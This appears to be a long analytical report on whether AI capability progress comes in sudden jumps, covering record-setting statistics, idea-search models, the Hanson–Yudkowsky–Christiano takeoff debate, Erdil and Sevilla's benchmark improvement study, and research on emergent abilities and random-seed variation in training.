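Adding up the sizes of innovations makes sense when they work together. But many ideas are alternatives to each other, so developers keep the best one and drop the rest. Progress then depends on how often a new idea beats the best so far.

Suppose researchers try ideas one at a time, and the quality of each is an independent draw from the same distribution. The nth idea has a 1-in-n chance of setting a record, because each of the n ideas is equally likely to be the best. As Krug explains in *Records in a changing world*, this is true whatever the distribution. The expected number of records in n tries is therefore

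1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

This number grows slowly, from 7.5 for a thousand tries to 14.4 for a million (Glick, *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards*). To check the formula, Glick counted the record highs and lows in 65 years of monthly rainfall in Vancouver, reading the figures both forwards and backwards. The series averaged 4.77 records, compared with the 4.76 predicted by the formula.

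Between the ath try and the bth, the expected number of new records is about ln(b/a). This means the expected number rises by about one each time the total number of tries grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, so the waits between records grow by about that factor too. According to Glick, the median wait between the second record and the third is 4 tries, and the medians for the next six waits are 10, 26, 69, 183, 490 and 1,316. Extremely long waits are common enough to make the mean wait infinite. *Breaking records in the evolutionary race* compares this pattern to punctuated equilibrium, the idea that species change little for long periods and then change rapidly.

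A field that searches blindly at a constant rate should therefore slow down. Athletic records are broken much more often than weather records, perhaps partly because more people compete. In a model by Yang that Krug describes, the number of tries grows by a factor of a each period, and the chance of a new record per period settles at (a − 1)/a. Yang estimated growth of about 8% between successive Olympics, which gives a chance of only 7%, too low to explain how often athletes set records. If AI researchers doubled the number of ideas they tried each year, the chance of a record in any year would settle at 50%.

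Records also keep coming if the typical quality of new ideas rises steadily. According to *On the records* (2017), one record makes another more likely in that case, but less likely if results only become more varied. Testers who see a record therefore can't tell whether the next is likely to come sooner or later than usual unless they know why the field is setting records.

#### Steady growth from rare large ideas

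*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) uses this kind of search to explain why patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment in the United States rose sixfold. In its model, researchers look for better production techniques, and breakthroughs become harder to find as technology advances, so the number of researchers has to keep growing just to maintain a constant flow of patents.

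An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), shows that productivity can grow at a constant percentage rate only if the average patented technique is the same percentage better than the one it replaces, however advanced the technology already is. Only a power-law tail has this property. According to the teaching note *Innovation as a search process*, the average improvement is 1/(α − 1), so it is 50% when α = 3 and 10% when α = 11.

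In this model, the chance that a new record is at least r times the old one is r^(−α) at every level of technology. Therefore, the jumps have a heavy tail in the original units and an exponential tail on a logarithmic scale. They don't get smaller in percentage terms as the field matures.

#### Steady growth from many small ideas

In Jones's model, steady growth doesn't require the quality of ideas to follow a power law. Ideas are recipes, and each ingredient is either in a recipe or left out, so N ingredients make 2^N recipes. Twenty ingredients make about a million recipes, and forty make about a trillion. If the quality of recipes has an exponential tail, the quality of the best of K recipes grows only as ln K. But ln(2^N) is proportional to N, so doubling the number of ingredients roughly doubles the quality of the best recipe. If the number of ingredients grows by a constant percentage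 each year, so does the quality of the best recipe.

The two models fit the same smooth growth curve but imply different jumps. In Jones's model with an exponential tail, each new record beats the old one by the same absolute amount on average, so the percentage gain shrinks as the record rises. By Jones's formulas, the average gain is about 7% with twenty ingredients and under 4% with forty. Records also become more frequent. If AI progress follows this model, jumps should shrink in percentage terms as the field matures.

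Jones suggests testing the models by counting valuable new ideas. Kortum's model predicts a constant flow of large ideas, while Jones's predicts a growing flow of small ones. Jones finds that patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all increased substantially. This supports Jones's thinner-tailed model. But Kortum counted only American inventors' patents and found little trend up to the early 1990s, so the result depends on which patents and years one counts. Patent counts can also rise because companies file more patents for the same amount of invention.

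A lognormal falls between the two. Jones shows that growth in his model would speed up if recipe quality were lognormal. Steady growth would require the number of tries to grow faster than in Kortum's model but more slowly than the number of recipes in Jones's. Researchers therefore can't tell from a smooth trend in AI capability which tail the underlying ideas have unless they also know how fast the number of tries has grown.

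#### What blind search leaves out

Both models treat each try as a random draw. Cunningham, in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, points out that a caveman would then be as likely as a software engineer to invent the Transformer. Jones's partial answer is that new ideas can become ingredients in later ones. Nobody could have combined telephones and semiconductors into a smartphone before both existed.

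But researchers choose what to try. If they can predict which ideas will work, they should find records more often than the 1-in-n rule implies. Cunningham argues that AI could greatly improve these predictions where results follow a pattern it can learn, as in protein folding. Where every result is independent of the others, AI would help only by making tests cheaper or faster. If AI does improve the predictions, the same number of experiments could produce more successes, so long gaps between past records would be a poor guide to the future.

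### What happens when developers bundle advances

Developers combine many advances in each release and often add more computation, so testers see all the gains at once.

Suppose a developer finds 24 advances that each make training 5% more efficient, and then trains a new model with all of them and four times as much computation. Together these changes are equivalent to increasing the old model's computation by a factor of 1.05^24 × 4, or about 13. If the developer had instead released four models, each adding six of the advances and using about 1.4 times as much computation as the last, each jump would have been equivalent to a factor of only 1.9. A large jump can therefore come entirely from small, equal steps, and more frequent releases would make it smaller.

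Bundling innovations makes jumps more similar in relative size when the sizes of the innovations have thin tails, but much less so when the tails are heavy. With heavy tails, a very large bundle usually gets most of its size from one innovation, so the chance that a bundle of n innovations exceeds some very large size is about n times the chance that a single innovation does. If the sizes of the innovations follow a power law, the sizes of the bundles therefore have the same tail exponent.

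A jump that combines several innovations may surprise only outsiders. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has noted that a private project can work on a technology for years before announcing it. The result looks like a leap to everyone except the project's staff, who saw gradual progress. Tests of a developer's internal models could therefore provide warning that tests of its public releases would not.

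In the interview with AI Impacts, Robin Hanson argued that big insights usually need many small, complementary ones before they work well, and that this smooths progress. It does if the system improves as each piece arrives. But if nothing works until every piece is in place, as with the first nuclear bomb, the whole gain comes when the last piece is added.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano

Hanson expects AI to progress like other technologies, with most of the value coming from many small innovations. As an example, he told AI Impacts about a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps make up a small fraction of the total change.

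His claim that most of the value is in small steps fits badly with the very uneven returns from patents, but better with the savings from improving existing oil-refining processes. His conclusion about AI could hold even if that claim is wrong. With 1,000 innovations and α = 1.5, the top tenth hold about 46% of the total, but the largest one typically holds only 3 or 4%, so no single team would get far ahead by finding it.

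#### How much should one AlphaGo Zero change?

AlphaGo Zero used no human knowledge of Go. It also improved very quickly without being able to redesign itself, which Eliezer Yudkowsky took as further evidence against Hanson's view. Hanson compared AlphaGo Zero to a single large earthquake, which he said should barely change anyone's estimates.

One large advance should change the estimated distribution less when the estimate already rests on many events. Suppose the Hill estimator gives a tail exponent of 2 from 500 past steps above some cut-off. A new step 100 times the cut-off lowers the estimate only to 1.97. With just 50 past steps, the same new step lowers it to 1.72, and a second step of that size lowers it to 1.52. This supports Hanson's view that two large lumps in a row would be much stronger evidence than one.

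The earthquake comparison also assumes that people already know roughly how heavy the tail is. The chance that a step above the cut-off is at least 100 times the cut-off is one in a million if α = 3 and one in a hundred if α = 1, so someone undecided between these values should learn a great deal from one such step. So Hanson's reply works if AI belongs with the many other technologies that economists have studied, but it is much weaker if AI is a separate population with few past cases. The dispute is over which of these is true.

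Hanson also argued that AlphaGo Zero and similar systems were narrow, and that experienced researchers could list the simplifying assumptions that made Go easier than most real problems. Yudkowsky answered that if the theory stops applying once systems become general, people might not learn it was wrong until too late. Hanson responded with the citation test. He also told AI Impacts that he would be influenced by examples of single big innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or by evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates.

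The Transformer, by far the largest advance in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, may be such an innovation. But much of its gain appeared gradually as training runs grew, so it supports Yudkowsky's claim about the size of innovations more than his claim about the suddenness of jumps.

#### Can improvement feed on itself?

Yudkowsky's other argument, which doesn't depend on a heavy tail, is that each improvement may make an AI system better at finding the next. If so, the steps are no longer independent, and past data on their sizes may be little help in predicting future ones.

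In the simple record model, each new record takes about 2.7 times as many tries as the one before. For this feedback to make records come faster and faster, each record therefore has to speed up research by more than that factor (e). If each record made research twice as fast, the waits would still lengthen by about a third each time. If it made research four times as fast, they would shorten by about a third. The threshold would be lower if AI also chose better ideas to try, and higher if experiments were limited by a fixed supply of chips.

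Smooth progress so far doesn't rule this out, because the feedback could have been below the threshold the whole time. But the argument doesn't show that AI will cross the threshold, or cross it suddenly. The feedback might strengthen gradually as AI systems take over more of the research, which would give testers time to measure it.

#### Do crowded fields have fewer jumps?

Christiano expects AI progress to be relatively continuous because so many people want to improve AI. When a goal is obviously valuable, researchers try many approaches and find the easy improvements early. A new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, as several oil-refining processes did in some respects. In a large field, people notice the new approach and invest in it before it overtakes the old one, so its performance passes the old one's gradually. Around the end of 2021, Christiano still gave about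 a 30% chance to a fast takeoff, in which the world economy doubles in one year without first doubling over four years. He gave only a 10 to 20% chance to the more extreme kind of scenario Yudkowsky expects.

How well this argument works depends on the tail. Under a power law with α = 1.5, the best idea has a 35% chance of being more than twice as good as the second-best, whether researchers have tried a thousand ideas or a million. Under a lognormal with σ = 1, the best idea's average lead over the second-best narrows from about a third after a thousand tries to about a fifth after a million. Under an exponential distribution, the average lead halves, from about 14% to 7%. Crowding therefore reduces the leader's advantage if the tail is thin or lognormal, but not if it is a power law. Even then, crowding may make progress smoother by increasing the number of innovations that add up.

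Critics have also asked where to draw the boundaries of a field. In 1903, many people were working on flight if balloons and airships count, but few were working on powered aeroplanes. Similarly, many people work on AI, but the decisive technique might come from an area that few of them are exploring. Christiano answers that such techniques usually take time to develop and attract money in the meantime. This may be less true of software, where turning an idea into a working program can take little time. A system could also be dangerous without the years of polishing that a commercial product needs.

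#### What would separate the three views

The most useful measurement would be the share of each year's log gain that comes from its largest innovation, compared at a fixed amount of computation. If the number of innovations grows from 100 to 10,000 a year, that share should fall by a factor of about 22 with α = 3, by a factor of only about two with α = 1.2, and not at all with α below 1. A steep fall would support Hanson and Christiano, while a share that stayed high would support Yudkowsky's view that a few insights outweigh the rest.

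Researchers could test Christiano's view against Hanson's by comparing crowded and neglected fields. Christiano's argument implies that large jumps should be concentrated in neglected fields, whereas Hanson expects lumpiness to be much the same in every field. If the time between records shortened while the number of researchers and the supply of chips stayed constant, that would be evidence of self-improvement. AI developers are in the best position to measure all this, because they know which advances went into each model and when they found them.

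## How large the improvements in AI benchmark records are

People outside AI companies rarely know which advances went into a model, but they can see its benchmark scores. Erdil and Sevilla used such scores to estimate how much each new record improves on the last, and how often a record beats the trend by a wide margin. Their study was a first attempt, and its AI data end in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released.

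### Why the study began with video games

Records on AI benchmarks are hard to study because the benchmarks use many kinds of score, and even the one with the most improvements had only about a dozen. Erdil and Sevilla therefore started with video-game speedruns, in which players compete to finish a game as fast as possible. Every speedrun record is a time, and popular games have dozens of records. Among the 100 most popular games on the main speedrunning website, Erdil and Sevilla found 25 categories with at least 50 records each, for a total of 1,731 records.

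The typical percentage improvement fell as a power of the number of earlier records, which is the "power law" in the paper's title. This is easy to confuse with a power-law tail, which describes how far single improvements rise above the typical one. The speedrun result is not evidence for or against such a tail.

The regularity improved forecasts slightly. Erdil and Sevilla fitted a model to the first ten records in each category and predicted the other 1,481 improvements. Its average error was 0.59%, against 0.77% for a forecast of no improvement. A similar model, with a simple rule for the time between records, predicted the record eight weeks ahead with an error of 3.2%, against 4.0%.

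### From percentages to log-odds

Erdil and Sevilla collected results from Papers with Code, a website that listed benchmark scores from published research. They kept only measures that run from 0 to 100%, which left 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks. One percentage point means more near 0% or 100% than near 50%, so they converted each score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose one model raises a benchmark record from 50% to 60% and another raises a different record from 90% to 98%. The first increases the odds of a right answer from 1 to 1.5, a rise of ln 1.5 − ln 1 = 0.41 in log-odds. The second increases the odds from 9 to 49, a rise of ln 49 − ln 9 = 1.69. The second improvement is smaller in percentage points but about four times as large in log-odds.

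Rises from very low scores are large on this scale too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that when FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, came out in 2024, the best models scored under 2%, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 later reached about 25%. That is a rise of at least 2.8, though several models contributed to it.

Whether log-odds or percentage points are more informative depends on the danger. If a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job 12% of the time, while a model at 98% finishes it 67% of the time. Going from 50% to 60% per step is a larger rise in percentage points but a smaller one in log-odds, and it leaves the chance of finishing close to zero, so log-odds is the better scale for this kind of job. But an attacker who can freely retry a single step gains little from either rise.

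### The model and its fit

Erdil and Sevilla assumed that

ln(improvement in log-odds) = α + β ln t + noise

where t is the number of earlier records on the benchmark and the noise follows a bell curve. The α here is an intercept, which sets the typical size of a benchmark's first improvement. It has no connection with the tail exponent, which happens to share the letter. Each benchmark has its own α, but the model assumes that these values cluster around a common average, so that a benchmark with only a few records can borrow information from the rest.

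They used the 254 benchmarks with at least three improvements, held back the last improvement on each, and fitted the model to the other 967 improvements. The table compares this fit with their fit to the first 50 records in each speedrun category.

| | Speedruns | AI benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 25 | 254 |
| Improvements used in the fit | 1,225 | 967 |
| β | −0.93 | −0.57 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1.07 | 1.08 |

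With an average α of −1.55, the median first improvement on an AI benchmark is 0.21 in log-odds, enough to take a score from 50% to about 55%. After ten records, the median falls to 0.06, which would take a score from 50% to a little over 51%. Each doubling in the number of earlier records cuts the typical improvement by about a third, compared with nearly half in speedruns.

The value of β also determines whether the records approach a limit. If β is below −1, the improvements shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. For speedruns, the estimate of β is too close to −1 to tell whether there is a limit. For AI benchmarks, it is well above −1, which Erdil and Sevilla took as a sign that models were still far from the best achievable scores. They still expected an eventual slowdown, because most benchmarks probably contain some errors that no model can avoid.

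On the 254 held-back improvements, the model's forecast error was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for a forecast of no improvement, on a measure that penalises large misses. But the forecast of no improvement was bound to be wrong, because the test included only improvements. In speedruns, a moving average of recent improvements was a stronger baseline, and the model's lead over it could have been due to chance. The AI series were too short for a good comparison with a moving average.

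They were also too short to establish how the improvements shrink. A version in which improvements decay exponentially did almost as well, with an error of 17.3%. *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, a summary by Epoch AI, the research group where both worked, calls the evidence tentative.

### Where "once in fifty" comes from

The study's best-known result is that roughly one in fifty improvements should be about ten times the size of recent ones. Erdil and Sevilla use rounded numbers to get this, with β as −0.5 and the standard deviation of the noise as 1. If a benchmark's first improvement is 1 unit of log-odds, the median shrinks to 55^(−0.5), or 0.135, after about 55 improvements. Another improvement of 1 unit would then be 7.4 times the median. Since ln 7.4 is about 2, that improvement lies two standard deviations above the trend, and a bell curve puts about 2% of cases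 beyond that point. They round 7.4 up to "an order of magnitude".

The rounding has a modest effect. With the fitted standard deviation of 1.08, about one improvement in 31 should be at least 7.4 times the median, and about one in 61 at least ten times the median. Roughly 2% of the actual errors were off by a factor of 7.4, which is also in line with the rounded model.

The "recent size" in this result means the median size on the fitted trend. Someone who compares each improvement with the one just before it will see tenfold increases more often, about once in 15 comparisons, because the earlier improvement may have been unusually small.

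How much an improvement of ten times the median raises a score depends on how many records the benchmark has already had. A first improvement of that size takes the score from 50% to 89%, while one after ten records takes it from 50% to 64%. A warning band has a fixed width, so an improvement is much less likely to skip it after many records. Under the model, the first improvement on an average benchmark has about a 1-in-13 chance of being at least as large as a band 1 unit wide, such as the range from 50% to 73%. The improvement after ten records has about a 1-in-250 chance. Tests of dangerous abilities are often new, so their odds are closer to those for a first improvement.

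### What the fit says about the tail

Erdil and Sevilla assumed bell-curve noise on a logarithmic scale, so improvement sizes in this model are lognormal around the trend. They did not test whether a power law would fit the largest improvements better.

If the assumption is right, benchmark improvements are about as unequal as scientific citations. The noise has a σ of 1.08, compared with 1.14 for the common citation curve. The largest tenth of improvements, each measured against its trend, would account for about 42% of the total. This inequality appears even though the scale is already logarithmic.

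The choice of tail hardly changes the once-in-fifty estimate but greatly changes estimates for rarer improvements. Under the lognormal, an improvement 100 times the median should occur about once in 100,000. If a power law with a tail exponent of 2 replaces the lognormal above ten times the median, the same improvement should occur about once in 6,000. A sample of 967 would probably contain no improvement that large under either curve.

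Erdil and Sevilla published their data, so a direct test is possible. Under the fitted model, about 47 of the 967 improvements should exceed six times the median, slightly fewer than the 50 values that Clauset and colleagues recommend for estimating an exponent. These might be enough to estimate the exponent roughly, but probably not to determine which curve is right.

The benchmarks also distort the largest values. Log-odds has no ceiling in theory, but on a test with 1,000 questions the highest score short of perfect is 99.9%, or 6.9 in log-odds. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, a flawless model scores 98%, or 3.9. A huge advance in ability could therefore look like a moderate improvement. Small differences near the top can also look large. On a 100-question test, one lucky guess could raise the score from 98 to 99, an increase of 0.70 in log-odds, which is more than the increase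 from 50 to 60.

The once-in-fifty calculation is for a benchmark with 55 improvements, but no AI benchmark in the sample had more than 13. The calculation therefore assumes that the trend continues for about four times as many improvements as anyone had observed.

Erdil and Sevilla also left out breaks in trend, where slow progress suddenly becomes fast, because they saw them in too few speedrun categories to model. In their model, the noise is independent from one record to the next, so a very large improvement doesn't change the forecast for later records. Grace's historical cases suggest that it should, since jumps in past technologies often coincided with a change in the rate of progress. If AI behaves the same way, large improvements will come in clusters, and treating each as a separate 1-in-50 event will underestimate the chance of two in a row.

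The records also can't show how heavy-tailed the underlying ideas are. The gaps between records grew far more slowly than they would under blind search at a constant rate. Erdil and Sevilla point out that if the rate of search can vary, almost any series of records is compatible with almost any tail.

### Benchmarks that stall and then leap

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues studied the same website without assuming a formula for the improvements. They used a neural network to sort 1,079 series of records in language and computer vision into three groups by the shape of their curves. Each series had at least five entries over at least a year. In 460 series, scores grew more or less continuously. In 378, they rose early and then levelled off, and in 241, or 22%, they stayed nearly flat and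 then rose sharply.

The 22% and the 1-in-50 estimate are roughly compatible, even though they define a large improvement differently. The 22% is the share of whole series that include a large improvement, while the 1-in-50 estimate is the chance that any single improvement is large. A series of ten improvements has about an 18% chance of including at least one 1-in-50 event.

Some of the leaps may also come from the choice of scale. Suppose each of four records raises a score by 1 unit of log-odds, taking it from 1.8% to 4.7%, 12%, 27% and 50%. The steps are equal in log-odds, but the last one provides nearly half of the gain in percentage points, so the curve seems to stall and then leap. If the score kept rising at the same rate, the next four records would be 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, and progress would seem to level off.

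Improvements on different benchmarks also appear to be related. In the maps by Ott and colleagues, large improvements on language tasks clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019. One general advance can set records on many benchmarks at once, so the 1,552 improvements may represent far fewer independent events, and the uncertainty about rare jumps is larger than the sample size implies. The data are also patchy, as about half of the 3,765 benchmarks that Ott and colleagues collected had results from fewer than three dates.

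### Records since 2021

No one appears to have refitted the model to records from 2022 to 2026. The closest thing to an update is the Aggregate State of the Art index in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025), which uses records from Papers with Code up to November 2024 and covers 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset. For each day, the index averages the relative improvements on benchmarks with new records, giving more weight to benchmarks with more entries. It multiplies this average by the number of improvements divided by the number of benchmarks added in the past year, then compounds the result from day to day, much like a stock-market index.

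On average, the index has doubled about every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk did not fit a distribution to its daily steps. Those steps would be a poor measure of jumps because they combine the size of improvements with their number. Of the ten steps labeled on their chart, one reflects improvements on 43 benchmarks, including English–German translation, and two early ones reflect a single benchmark each.

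The size of an improvement in the index also depends on how the benchmark reports its results. If the benchmark reports accuracy, a rise from 90% to 98% counts as a 9% improvement, less than half the 20% for a rise from 50% to 60%. If it reports the error rate, the rise from 90% to 98% becomes a fall from 10% to 2% and counts as an 80% improvement. A study of jump sizes would have to go back to the individual records and put them on a common scale, as Erdil and Sevilla did.

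Measuring the size of these improvements has become harder in some ways. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast milestones in AI capability and became an audit of the evidence. It found that new versions of a benchmark didn't always keep the old scale, that testing procedures changed, and that many repeated results depended on a few sources. A change in scale or testing procedure can look like a jump in a series of records, or hide one. Models also approach the maximum score on a benchmark quickly, which keeps each series short. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers a way around this by combining many benchmarks into one long scale, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

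### How safety reports summarise the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) cites Erdil and Sevilla for its statement that sudden large improvements are "unlikely but cannot be ruled out", and calls the evidence suggestive at best and highly limited. That is a fair summary of the study, but the report uses it to support a broader claim, that sudden large and broad improvements in AI algorithms are rare. Erdil and Sevilla measured improvements on one benchmark at a time. They did not measure how many benchmarks improved together, or whether the improvements came from better algorithms or more computation.

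Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also concludes that the record so far suggests few discontinuities. It gives the most weight to the possibility of threshold effects, where a certain level of coherent reasoning, for instance, might unlock several new abilities at once. It advises caution because no theory rules out sudden gains. A model like Erdil and Sevilla's could not predict such a threshold, since it predicts each improvement only from the number of earlier records.

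The section on future capabilities in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not repeat the earlier statement. It says instead that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are.

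## Sudden gains on single tasks as models are scaled up

Successive record-holders on a benchmark often differ in design, training data and size. Researchers isolate the effect of size by comparing models in a *family*, which share a design and differ mainly in how much computation went into training them. On some tasks, the small models all fail and a larger one suddenly succeeds. This leap may not appear as a jump between records, because another developer's model may already do the task. It still matters for how much warning developers get, because they use small models to judge what a larger one will do.

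*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, but the 13-billion-parameter version did far better. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

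Repeated failures on a task are easy to misread. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and its developers suggested its design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, later scored above chance with about eight times as much computation as GPT-3.

### Smooth progress, sudden scores

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the scoring often creates the leap. Many tests give no credit unless the whole answer is right. If an answer takes L independent steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, its chance of getting them all right is p^L. The table shows how p^L changes as p rises smoothly.

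| Accuracy per step | Success on a 5-step task | Success on a 20-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 85% | 44% | 4% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

On the 20-step task, raising accuracy per step from 95% to 99% raises the success rate from 36% to 82%. Small tests exaggerate the jump because they can miss low success rates. A model that gets 80% of steps right completes about 1% of such tasks, so it has about a 31% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100, which would make it look wholly incapable.

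Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on two arithmetic tasks with the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong symbols instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with scale. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The 92% figure would be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks used those rules anyway, but that wouldn't affect the arithmetic results.

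Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. They found that larger models assigned higher probabilities to the right answers, even among models too small to score above chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because performance also jumped on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to get a long string of steps right.

All-or-nothing scoring accounts for many of the reported leaps, but not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, a 2024 study, scored models on MMLU and a second exam benchmark by the probability they gave to the correct choice, and still found tipping points. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found the same on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*.

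### Why the leap can still be real

Even when the underlying progress is smooth, a user who needs the whole task done sees a jump from a model that almost always fails to one that usually finishes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that the all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about, and that researchers may not find a score that improves smoothly until a jump has shown them what to look for.

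The finer score is still useful to testers because it lets them set an earlier alarm, though it doesn't make the ability any less dangerous. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous when it completes a 20-step task 80% of the time, and that testers set their alarm at 20%. The error rate per step falls from about 7.7% to 1.1% between those points, so a single release that cuts errors sevenfold can take a model from just below the alarm to the danger level. If testers instead set the alarm at 80% accuracy per step, a release would have to cut errors about 18-fold to do the same.

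The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and final. A model that notices and corrects its own mistakes would succeed more often than the formula implies. An attacker who can easily retry would also succeed more often. With a 1% chance per attempt, about 70 attempts give an even chance of at least one success. Such an attacker therefore becomes dangerous well before the score jumps.

### When training runs succeed or fail by chance

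*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. Developers usually train one model of each size, but the result depends partly on a random seed, which sets the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of the same model, changing only the seed. On some tasks the copies split into two clusters, one that had learned the skill and one that had not.

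Suppose, for example, that successful training runs score 90% and failed ones 5%, and that the share of successful runs is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing model sizes. The average score rises from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%, but the most common score stays at 5% for the first two sizes and then jumps to 90%. Someone who trains one model of each size will probably see such a jump.

The researchers found this pattern in small Transformers that had to add numbers longer than any they had seen in training. They trained 200 copies of each model size on numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. As the models grew, the most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the average rose more gradually. In a similar counting task, with 250 copies of each size, accuracy jumped suddenly as size increased for one random seed and improved almost steadily for another.

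Size mattered as well as chance, since some models were too small to learn addition at all. The first successes appeared abruptly, at three layers in one series of models and at two attention heads per layer in another. An attention head is a part of the network that selects which earlier text to use. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above these, so a tester with one run per size would have overestimated the minimum size needed.

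For a more realistic test, Zhao and colleagues took a language model with half a billion parameters, reset its final layers at random and trained it further. They did this 80 times for each mix of training data. When 5% of the data came from MMLU, most copies scored near zero because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, one group of copies still scored near zero, while the rest scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around the guessing level or better. A model three times as large reached that point with only 10%. Most of this jump came from learning to answer in the right format, which is a much smaller achievement than learning the subjects.

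A third experiment shows that average accuracy can jump too. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a shortcut based on word order. The researchers varied the share of other training sentences that supported the correct rule. When that share reached 10%, average accuracy on new sentences rose from near zero to about 80%, although some of the 80 copies of the model still scored zero.

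In all three settings, the clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain them. If clusters like these are common, the sizes of jumps on a single task won't follow a lognormal or a power law. Most increases in model size will change the score a little, a few will move it from one cluster to the other, and changes of intermediate size will be rare.

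Clusters would also make it less reassuring when a model fails a test for a dangerous skill. Suppose that 30% of training runs at one size acquire the skill, and 90% at the next size up. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 63% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed. The smaller model's failure shows only that it lacks the skill, and a competitor's model of the same size might have it.

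The evidence so far comes from small models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten copies of each size. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while every copy of the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The skill arrived abruptly when a few attention heads learned which earlier text to attend to. Copying those heads' attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump recovered most of the improvement. Chance may play the same role when frontier models learn harder skills, but training dozens of copies to find out would be far too expensive.

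### How large the sudden gains have been

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* surveys the literature on such leaps and finds that general capability, averaged over many tasks, has risen fairly smoothly with computation. One study it cites predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's computation. Another extrapolated performance on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computation, with errors of up to 20 points. That is less reassuring, because an error that large could hide a whole warning band.

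Most of the reported leaps on single tasks were 50 percentage points or less. The survey found only a few in which a model went from guessing to scoring over 90%. It describes two: GPT-3 on MAWPS, a set of math word problems, and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, a task that researchers had chosen because larger models did badly on it. Each model used roughly ten times as much training computation as the previous model, or more, though the figure for GPT-4 relies on outside estimates.

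Since training computation grows about fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. A model trained halfway through might have scored somewhere in the middle, or it might have failed completely if the skill is one that models either have or lack. We can't tell which from two examples with nothing measured in between.

The survey is good evidence that models rarely go from failing a task to mastering it in one jump when developers scale up gradually. But smaller jumps can also come without warning. A 45-point rise from 15% to 60%, for example, skips a warning band of 20% to 50%. DeepMind doesn't report how many tasks the underlying studies covered, so the survey can't show how often jumps of each size occur or how heavy the tail of their distribution is.

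Most of these studies also varied the model's size without changing how it was used. Better prompts, tools or further training can make a model more capable at little cost. DeepMind warns that if someone outside the company discovers such a method, users could suddenly gain abilities that nobody had tested for safety. A method's effect on small models can be a poor guide to its effect on large ones, as with scale-dependent algorithms. Wei and colleagues describe a technique for training models to follow instructions that worsened models trained with up to 7 × 10^21 operations but improved those trained with around 10^23.

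### Can developers see a leap coming?

If every small model scores zero, their scores have no trend to extrapolate. Forecasters therefore need a measurement that already varies among small models.

One option is to score a model on how well it predicts each next piece of text in a correct worked solution, as Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) did in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps. The researchers used these scores to forecast accuracy later in training, after up to 18 times as much computation, with roughly half the error of existing methods.

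Another method is to make the test easier by a controlled amount. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of the solution and varied how much they revealed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models in one family scored near zero until they had used 10^22 operations. With half the words of the solution visible, models with a thousandth of that computation scored above 7%. The researchers fitted one curve to both model size and amount of help, then used it to predict how a large model would score with no help.

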